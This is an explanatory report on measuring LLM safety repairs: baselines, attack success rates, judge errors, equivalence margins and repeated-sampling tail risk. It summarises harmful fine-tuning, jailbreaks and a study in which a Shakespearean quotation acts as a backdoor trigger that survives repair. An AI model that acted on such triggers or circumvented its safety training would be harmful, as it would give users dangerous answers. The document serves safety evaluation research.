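# When returning to baseline safety scores is the wrong success criterion for an intervention

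## How safety studies use a baseline as the target

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. That text covers dangerous subjects as well as harmless ones, so developers add a second stage, safety training. They show the model good answers, or reward the answers people prefer, until it declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. According to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), this stage produces the refusals that attackers later try to reverse.

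Safety training is easy to undo, and many researchers work on protecting or repairing it. In a typical experiment, they measure a model's safety, damage or attack the model, and then apply an intervention, a change meant to make it safer. They count the intervention a success if the safety score returns to its starting value, the baseline. The baseline is the right target for some questions, but a model can reach it and still be unsafe.

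### Damage, attack and scoring

Most of the studies below make models less safe by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Even harmless data can have this effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly every harmful request and trained them on just 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then answered 85.7% of the harmful requests.

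In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords the prompt, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or adding a strange string of characters, until the model answers something it would otherwise refuse. The model's weights don't change. Unlearning deliberately changes a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data.

The usual score is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests in a test for which a judge calls the model's answer harmful. Guo and colleagues' formula allows each request one answer. (Papers also call this number the harmful rate or harmfulness score, even when the requests are plain and nobody is attacking.)

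The judge can be a person, a program or another model. *DataShield* (2026) uses GPT-4o, which grades each answer from 1 to 5, and counts a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the majority vote of three judge models. It tests separately for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. This test matters because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

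### Four reference points with one name

"Baseline" can mean at least four things in this work.

In repair studies, the baseline is usually the same model before the damage. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) aims for "a safety level comparable to the initially aligned model".

In jailbreak defence, the baseline can be the model's score on plain harmful requests, which may be very different from its score under attack. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports each result with its difference from the original model, Llama-2-7b-chat, so the original's scores can be calculated. The original answered 99.95% of plain harmful requests safely, but only 82.96% of requests wrapped in jailbreaks. A repaired model that handles 83% of jailbreaks safely has therefore fully recovered the original's jailbreak score, but is still 17 points below its score on plain requests.

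In unlearning, the natural reference is a model that was never trained on the data to be unlearned. Researchers call this a retain model and have to train it from scratch. The model from before unlearning can't serve as the reference because it had the knowledge that the method should remove.

A company preparing a release has a fourth reference, the version its customers already use. Matching that version's score shows that the new release is no worse on the test, but gives little information about how risky either version is.

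Some studies also use "baseline" for things that are not targets for recovery. Yi and colleagues use it for the methods they compare theirs against, and Guo and colleagues use it for a model that has not yet had any safety training.

### A recovery study from start to finish

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, show how the pre-damage baseline works in practice. They fine-tuned five open chat models, with 2 to 13 billion weights, for five separate tasks: writing database queries, writing shell commands, summarising chats, spotting AI-polished abstracts and detecting toxic prompts. They mixed zero, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs into each dataset, or the 392 pairs that GPT-4o missed when it filtered the 1,500. This produced 125 damaged models. With 1,500 pairs, the attack success rate exceeded 50% in 24 of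 the 25 models.

The repair starts by running 256 harmful prompts through both the damaged model and the original. For each model, the researchers average the internal values at the end of the prompts, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, and call this average the model's "harmful direction". Fine-tuning has shifted this direction, so the algorithm checks whether moving each weight towards its original value would bring the two directions closer together. Of the weights that would, it selects those with the strongest effect, 0.2% per round, and resets them to their original values, for up to 20 rounds. If the model's performance at its job falls by more than 5% in the first five rounds, the procedure restarts with an extra step that reverses a fifth of each round's changes.

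So the original model serves as the target twice. The repair copies its weights, and the test compares scores with its score.

For that test the researchers put 700 harmful questions from 14 categories to each model and used a separately trained model as the judge. On average, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 33.25% to 1.74% and job performance by 2.93%. The five original models average about 3.7% on the same questions, so on this test the repaired models were safer than the undamaged originals. According to Yang and colleagues, the repair also moves the model's reaction to harmless prompts closer to its reaction to harmful ones, so it refuses some requests that the original answered. That could just as well produce over-refusal. The researchers measured job performance and, for some models, scores on five general benchmarks, but none of these tests consists of harmless requests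 that look harmful.

One number can express how far a repair has gone, the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (damaged − treated) / (damaged − baseline)

A hypothetical model gives harmful answers to 2% of test requests. Bad fine-tuning raises this to 60%, and a repair brings it back to 2%. The recovered fraction is (60 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 1, a complete recovery. If the repair had only reduced the rate to 10%, the fraction would be 50/58, or 0.86. A model that went from 20% to 60% and back to 20% would also score 1, even though it still gives harmful answers to one request in five.

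Yang and colleagues also ran a harsher version of their experiment, fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. Their scores on the 700 questions give these fractions:

| Model | Baseline | Damaged | Treated | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6% | 52.9% | 1.4% | 1.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 33.1% | 1.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 0.98 |
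| Mistral 7B | 11.7% | 48.0% | 0.7% | 1.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.4% | 45.7% | 0.6% | 1.04 |

Llama 2 13B and Qwen 7B both end at 0.6%, yet one falls short of full recovery and the other exceeds it. Mistral 7B has the best recovered fraction, largely because its baseline was the worst. The recovered fraction measures repair relative to each model's starting point, so using it to rank these models by safety gives the wrong order.

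Whether a safety score counts as a return to baseline also depends on the equivalence margin, the largest difference that researchers declare acceptable before they run the test. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a newer and larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, and describe its safety as back at the level before fine-tuning. Its baseline was 2.4%, and the five repaired versions scored between 4.3% and 5.1%. Those scores are far below the 50% or more of the damaged versions, but about twice the baseline.

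### Different papers, different baselines

A baseline depends on both the model and the test. In Yang and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B's attack success rate before any damage was 11.7% on the main question set and 35.5% on another set, HEx-PHI.

Test setups can vary more between papers than within one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note that the papers on two highly cited methods with confusingly similar names, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, used different harmful questions, judges and training settings. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) corrects a model after fine-tuning. Where a layer's changes point away from the direction that safety training took, the method projects them back onto it. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed module that shields safety-related features during fine-tuning.

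Comparing the Safe LoRA paper's results with those in the SaLoRA paper, which tests Safe LoRA as a competing method, shows how much this matters. Both papers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no harmful content, and then applied Safe LoRA.

| | Hsu and colleagues | *SaLoRA* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 11 categories based on company usage policies | 30% of the AdvBench set |
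| Judge | List of refusal keywords | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 1 |
| Learning rate (size of each training step) | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Baseline | 3.03% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.67% | 23.7% |
| After Safe LoRA | 6.67% | 15.7% |
| Recovered fraction | 0.96 | 0.34 |

The same repair on the same model undoes 96% of the damage in one paper. In the SaLoRA paper's main test, it undoes 34% with the smaller of two adapter sizes and 54% with the larger. Nearly everything else in the set-up differed, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible. Authors may also tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

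Vishnubhotla and colleagues then ran their own comparison, with four newer models and 1,840 harmful questions from several sources. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the undamaged models' attack success rates ranged from 5.11% to 27.01%. Qwen-3-4B had the highest rate, but it fell to 8.46% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics. The recovered fraction is meaningless in this case because there was no damage to recover from, and a return to baseline would triple the harmful answers. An 8-billion-weight Llama model given the same mathematics training ended well below its starting score on one question set and above it on another.

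Safety scores vary even when a single laboratory repeats the same recipe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices in a training run. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The "damaged" term in the recovered fraction can therefore vary by nine percentage points by chance.

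### What the baseline is good for

Within one study, the baseline is still the only fair reference for deciding who caused a fault, because it separates new damage from old faults, which no absolute score can do. Suppose a company fine-tunes Mistral 7B on clean database queries. In Yang and colleagues' tests, such a model had an attack success rate of 13.7%, but Mistral 7B already had a rate of 11.7% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning accounts for two percentage points, but without the baseline the company could be blamed for the full 13.7%.

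Comparing scores with the baseline also keeps the measuring instrument constant. Hsu and colleagues' keyword judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it sometimes flags a safe reply. But it makes the same mistake before the damage and after the repair, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the error. In their harshest test, Llama 2's score rose from 3.03% to 95.76% after training on 100 harmful examples, then returned to 3.03% after the repair. Even readers who distrust the keyword list can accept that the repair removed a very large, real change.

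The obvious alternative target, zero harmful responses, rewards a model for refusing everything, whereas the original model was at least useful enough for somebody to want it. Unlike a retain model, the original is also available in any repair study and easy to test.

A return to baseline is the right criterion for judging whether this damage was undone on this test, provided the scores are precise enough to show a return. Problems arise when people use the same result to judge whether the model is safe.

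### Three objections

The baseline may itself be unsafe. Guo and colleagues assume that a safety-trained model has an attack success rate near zero "by design". But in the SaLoRA paper, a later version of Mistral 7B answered 47.8% of the harmful questions before any fine-tuning. An intervention that fully restored that baseline would leave the model answering nearly half of them.

An average can also miss harmful behaviour that is rare overall or confined to a few requests or contexts. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests when a Shakespearean quotation came first, then tried to repair them with 50 examples of refusals. On plain harmful requests, one Llama chat model had an attack success rate of 0% both before and after the repair, so a test without the quotation would have found no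 problem either time. With the quotation in front, the rate was 82% before the repair and 88% after it.

The last objection is that the test may no longer fit the inputs the model will meet or the outputs it now produces (distribution shift). After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, it also answered harmful requests with single letters. The judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. These errors made the model look less safe than it was. They also undermine the argument that using the same judge keeps its mistakes constant, because the judge was now reading a kind of answer that the original model never gave. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the model's new task, which would test the risk in actual use but would also require a new baseline.

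## What equal safety scores can and cannot prove

An attack success rate summarises one model's answers to one list of requests. A researcher who concludes from two such rates that a repaired model is as safe as the original is making a broader claim, for instance about how both models would answer all the harmful requests that people might send. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the quantity that a score is meant to estimate, which here is the quantity behind that broader claim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable.

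### What fixes the estimand

Four choices determine what an attack success rate is meant to estimate (its estimand). The goals are all the harmful requests that the test list represents. The conditions are what the attacker may do and the model's settings. The success criterion is the definition of a harmful answer as an ideal expert would apply it, which the judge only approximates. The aggregation rule combines the results of several attempts at a request into one verdict.

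Chouldechova and colleagues find that published jailbreak research includes comparisons between success rates measured in different ways. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, while a rival attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. For their own attack, they sampled 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but for GCG they sampled only one answer. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the two percentages don't show which attack is better.

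Problems with the goals are harder to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests about political activities from a jailbreak benchmark and found one clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. Chu and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, had assumed that answering any of the ten would break the policy. A repair that taught a model to refuse all ten would lower its attack success rate in this category, but much of the improvement could be over-refusal.

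The framework covers attacks made through prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that use a model's weights or retrain it, which they say need a different set-up. The final test in a repair study fits the framework because researchers send the same requests to both models. Researchers would have to extend the framework to ask how a repaired model would respond to a second round of bad fine-tuning, by adding the training data and the amount of training to the conditions.

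### Two models that both score 1%

Equal scores can mislead even when researchers test both models in the same way. Suppose two hypothetical models receive the same 100 harmful requests. Model A always gives a harmful answer to one of the requests and never to the other 99. Model B has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request. With one attempt per request, both have an expected attack success rate of 1%.

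Now let an attacker retry. If a request has a per-request risk of p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^k. So:

chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models can have the same 1% attack success rate on a single attempt per request but different rates over repeated attempts. If attacks on model A always succeed for 1% of requests and never for the rest, its rate stays at 1% however many attempts are made. If every request to model B has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt, its rate rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, after 100 attempts.

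Which model is worse depends on who is using it. A patient person with a particular harmful goal will probably get what they want from model B, whatever the goal is, while model A will always refuse 99 out of 100 such people. But anyone who sends model A's one bad request gets a harmful answer every time, and if that request is the most dangerous of the hundred, A may be the worse model. A is also worse if the attacker needs to get harmful answers reliably, say to build a service on them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter score for this purpose, which counts a request only if all k attempts succeed. The score is then the average of p^k over the requests, which is still 1% for model A and practically zero for model B. Someone who sends one randomly chosen request, once, is equally likely to get a harmful answer from either model.

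Models A and B are the two extremes for a given average risk. Over many attempts, the most requests fail at least once when every request carries the same risk, as in B, and the fewest when all the risk comes from requests that always fail, as in A. A one-attempt score of 1% is compatible with anywhere from 1% to 63% of requests failing at least once in 100 attempts. A repaired model and its baseline can both score 1% and be at opposite ends of that range. Developers can start to tell such models apart by repeating the test and recording the results for each request, since model A always fails on the same one.

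*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between by describing the spread of per-request risk with a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average risk is α / (α + β). When the average is 1% and α is 0.1, most requests are almost perfectly safe and a few are much riskier, and under this model an attacker breaks 22% of requests within 100 attempts each. When α is 1, the risk is more even and the attacker breaks 50%. As the number of attempts N grows, the share of unbroken requests shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α.

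Because of this, the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes small random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. They also used only 100 attempts per request to predict success rates over 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. This makes it practical to compare a repaired model with its baseline over many attempts, but the fitted curve applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so researchers have to fit it again after an intervention.

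Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect in a real model. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next fragment of text, and sampled 49 answers per request under each setting. One of these settings is temperature, which makes the choice more random. In the 13-billion-weight model, one-attempt success stayed near 0.2 under most settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. Success over 49 attempts, however, climbed as the temperature went up. At higher temperatures many requests succeeded less often than before, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The two changes cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts the small chances added up. (The cancellation was weaker in the 7-billion-weight model, where one-attempt success rose more clearly with temperature.)

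This experiment shows that a steady one-attempt score is no evidence against the possibility that repairs spread risk in the same way. It doesn't show that they do, because the model's weights were the same throughout.

Published results often leave out information that readers need to check them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counts four harmful cases among 328 requests. Anthropic sampled five answers per request, and in one of the four cases about half of the answers were bad. Because the report counts requests rather than answers, readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

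### When the judge's errors change

So far the judge has been perfect. Let a be the true attack success rate with one attempt per request. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then:

expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true harmful-answer rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. Equal scores can be just as misleading, because the second system would also score 0.46 if its true rate were 0.27 and the judge's error rates on it stayed the same.

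A judge with the same error rates for both models distorts the comparison less, but the measured difference is still (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, misses 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of harmless ones, so TPR − FPR is 0.457 and a real gap of eight percentage points would measure as less than four. The recovered fraction is unaffected because it is a ratio of two differences, so the factor cancels. MLCommons compares each system with a fixed reference for a similar reason, but warns that the errors may vary between systems and attacks and so may not cancel everywhere.

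An intervention can change the error rates simply by changing how a model writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite them as stories. New human labels for the stories agreed completely with the original labels. The judges' error rates give these counts:

| Judge | Flagged as harmful, original answers | Flagged as harmful, story versions |
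|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55 | 39 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 58 |

The correct value in every cell is 50. If a repair only made a model's tone more literary, its safety score could improve by 16 points under the HarmBench classifier but would get slightly worse under Llama Guard 3. Many repairs do change tone, because they train the model on new answers written in one particular style.

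Researchers can turn the formula round to recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Researchers estimate the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled. Labelling is expensive, but using the same error rates for every model to save on it can give the wrong result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge's TPR − FPR on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. (The judge was marking answers as correct or incorrect, but the formula is the same.) In his case study, sharing the error rates between models ranked the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. A repair study would need human labels for answers from both the baseline and the repaired model.

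A weak judge's failure count cannot be corrected when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised roughly a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with customer-transaction systems. In one batch it flagged no failures, so there was nothing to scale up.

Repeated attempts can also make a safe model look unsafe. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will show an attack success rate of 63% over 100 attempts, by the same arithmetic as for model B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that several attacks looked much weaker after a correction for false positives. In one comparison, the attack that ranked first without the correction ranked last with it. The paper suggests collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

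### No failures in 320 requests

Suppose that a repaired model gives no harmful answers to 320 requests, and neither did its baseline. Both score 0%. If the true rate is p, a test of n independent requests comes back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing a clean result is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

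For 320 requests this is 0.93%, close to the quick estimate of 3/n. If the baseline's true rate were 0.01% and the repaired model's were 0.2%, twenty times higher, both tests would still come back clean about half the time. If the repaired model's risk were the same for every request, as in model B, a true rate of 0.93% would also mean a 61% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

The upper limit assumes that the requests are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of the same few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 320 requests provide as much information as about 168 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.8%. Kaur calls this a rough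 approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

A reader also has to know that the count was exactly zero, because one failure in 320 is 0.3%, which many authors would round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's published result of 0%, without a denominator or a rounding rule, doesn't establish that there were no failures.

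Clean results have value, and Kaur argues against dismissing them. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test of 299 requests would find no failures less than 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence against a rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% to the same standard takes 2,995 requests.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that researchers need about 3,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention has halved a harm rate of 1%. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, the chance is 23%. A doubling from 0.5% to 1% would be about as easy to miss. Researchers should therefore usually expect no significant difference from the baseline in a test of this size, even if the repaired model's harm rate is twice as high.

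### How close counts as equal

To show that two models are nearly equal, researchers need data that rule out a difference big enough to matter. Before the test, they choose an equivalence margin, ideally the smallest difference they would care about. They then run two tests, a standard procedure that *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. One test has to rule out that the new score is at least the margin above the baseline, and the other that it is at least that far below. In practice, researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare equivalence if the whole interval lies within the margin.

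*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether AI safety scores stay equivalent when models run inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Only 4 of 12 comparisons were equivalent within a margin of two percentage points. The study also found a scaffold with a statistically significant effect that was still within the margin, so a real difference can be too small to matter.

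None of Yang and colleagues' five repaired versions of Qwen 2.5 32B returned to baseline by the same two-point standard. They scored 1.9 to 2.7 points above it, and with 700 questions, the interval around even the 1.9-point difference would extend beyond 2. Two points is arguably too generous a margin for this model, since it would allow the score to almost double from its 2.4% baseline.

A narrow margin is expensive. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of test items needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when two models really are equal:

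n = (2.49 / margin)² × d

Here d is the share of requests on which the two models get different verdicts. If d is 5% for a repaired model and its baseline, testing with a two-point margin requires about 770 requests, and testing with a one-point margin requires about 3,100.

Singh studies compression, which makes models smaller and cheaper to run. Developers often describe a compressed model as practically equivalent to the original. Singh audited 16 such claims and found no margin declared in advance for any of them. He also collected 145 comparisons in which the compressed model and the original had exactly the same test score. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right. The same thing could happen in safety tests, where a repaired model could stop answering 14 harmful requests, start answering 14 others, and keep the same score.

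Setting the margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose, because researchers can always choose one wide enough to fit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its results, but uses them only to state which effects the data exclude, and it calls one result inconclusive because the margin is so wide.

### What drug trials add

Doctors would accept a slightly less effective new drug if it were cheaper or had fewer side effects than the existing one. Medical researchers test such drugs with a non-inferiority trial, which has to show only that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a given margin. Most claims that a model has returned to baseline are non-inferiority claims, since few people would object if the repaired model were safer than baseline.

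According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators set two limits on the margin and tell researchers to use the narrower one. The new drug should typically keep at least half of the old drug's advantage over no treatment, and the loss should be no larger than doctors would accept. In the earlier hypothetical, bad fine-tuning moved the model's score from 2% to 60%, so the first limit alone would allow a repaired model to score 31%, a recovered fraction of 0.5. Hardly anyone would release such a model. The margin for a safety repair has to be based on how much harm people will accept, which the baseline score doesn't measure.

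Non-inferiority also assumes that the old treatment works. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that researchers usually learn little from comparing two treatments when neither has much evidence behind it. Matching an untested baseline has the same weakness.

When a trial aims to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, finding no difference counts as success. A trial that can't distinguish an effective treatment from a useless one can therefore make a bad drug look good. *Through the looking glass* calls the ability to make this distinction assay sensitivity, and notes that European regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible to check for it. In repair studies, the damaged model is a good substitute for the placebo group. If it scores 60% and the baseline 2%, the test can clearly detect that kind of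 damage. Li and colleagues' plain requests fail this check because they didn't detect the damage that the Shakespearean quotation revealed. An error-prone judge also makes a margin easier to meet. With the MLCommons judge's error rates, a real worsening of four points would appear as 1.8 points, which is within a two-point margin.

### When each version is compared only with the last

A margin permits a small loss, and small losses can add up over successive trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and the treatment that passes that trial may be slightly worse again. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves, where manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous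 one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard, each with some chance of passing a trial against the one before it.

A developer who compares each release with the last can repeat this pattern. Suppose the first version of a model has an attack success rate of 2%, the margin is two points, and each update adds 1.5 points. With enough test requests, every update passes. After the fifth, the rate is 9.5%, almost five times the original. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* explicitly warns that its own limits don't rule out this kind of slow accumulation.

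*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. For a model, that would mean keeping the first version, or at least its answers, and comparing each release with it as well as with the previous release. This stops the slow decline across releases, but it doesn't make the first version safe. A fixed ceiling on the harm rate would limit both the decline and the first version's harm rate.

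### Contexts that the test leaves out

People use a model in many contexts: plain questions, stories, long conversations, other languages. If context i accounts for a share wᵢ of all requests, and the model gives harmful answers to a share rᵢ of the requests in it, then:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A test score has the same form, but the test's authors choose the weights. When they leave a context out, its weight is zero, and zero times any rate is zero. In this hypothetical example, an intervention makes a model dangerous whenever a certain quotation comes first:

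| Context | Share of test | Share of use | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests inside a story | 0% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Requests after the quotation | 0% | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The test score is 0% both times, but the rate in use rises from 0.45% to 1.33%, almost threefold. Adding more plain requests to the test would narrow the confidence interval around zero but would not help find the quotation. Kaur states the general rule that a clean result on the test's requests sets no upper limit on harm in use unless something links those requests to the ones made in use.

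Giving a context a small weight in the overall score is little better than leaving it out. If requests with the quotation made up 1% of the test, the model could go from never failing on them to always failing, and the score would rise by only one point, which is within a two-point margin. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each context separately, with its own margin and enough requests to test it.

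Kaur also measured how much tests can differ from ordinary use by comparing two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries on a standard measure of text similarity. Requests within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks' designers intended some gap, since most people aren't attacking the model, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. Attackers also choose how often to use each kind of prompt. Someone who discovers the quotation will use it every time, so the relevant rate for that person is 88%.

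Random sampling from real use partly addresses this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the total probability of all the kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen. To check its estimates, it treats 4,961 recorded sessions as the entire population, so that the probability of each kind of failure is known exactly, and repeatedly draws 3,000 sessions at random. Such an estimate can put an upper limit on the share of actual use that involves undiscovered failures, but it can't identify them, and it applies only to the population the sessions came from. Developers need a fresh sample after an intervention that changes the model's answers or a release that brings in different users.

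## How often baseline models fail when asked repeatedly

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) counted how often undamaged models fail over many attempts. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained models of the kind that a repair study uses as its baseline.

Each model first answered every request once by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next fragment of text. It then answered every request 10,000 times by random sampling at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

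| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score but end up ten points apart with repeated attempts. Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen until about 1,000 attempts per request, and to more after that.

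Llama-3.1-8B falls between models A and B. If every request carried a 1.6% risk per attempt, about 80% of requests would produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts. When Angell and colleagues made 100 attempts at each request in a subset of 100, 11% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Most requests therefore carry a much smaller risk, which takes thousands of attempts to show up.

Greedy decoding hides such risks because it always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting a refusal and a 40% chance of starting a harmful answer. Greedy decoding will always produce the refusal, but random sampling will produce the harmful answer two times in five. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, use the term "concealed risk" for requests where the greedy answer is safe but at least one sampled answer is harmful.

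Greedy scores are attractive because they are easy to reproduce. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plain harmful requests to four models and collected 20 answers per request from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of five answers at the same temperature for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 90.3% at temperature 1. The greedy score is steadier because it leaves out most of the variation that users will meet.

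### Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means judging over three million answers per model, which is too much work to repeat after every intervention. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

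To make the less safe version, the researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it while the model writes makes the model refuse less. They can also blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Both adjustments keep the altered model's answers close to ones the original might give.

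They choose the strength of these changes using a tenth of the requests, then apply the same settings to all of them. For each request, they sample k answers from the altered model and have the judge mark each one. The estimate is:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model would. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as only 1/2,000 of an answer. On average the correction is exact, because multiplying q(x) by p(x)/q(x) gives p(x). This requires the altered model to have some chance of writing every answer the original could write.

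Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Then 500 ordinary samples have a 5% chance of including one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 500 samples from it will contain about 100. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If all the weights were equal, the typical error would be about 9% of the true rate, compared with nearly 450% for ordinary sampling.

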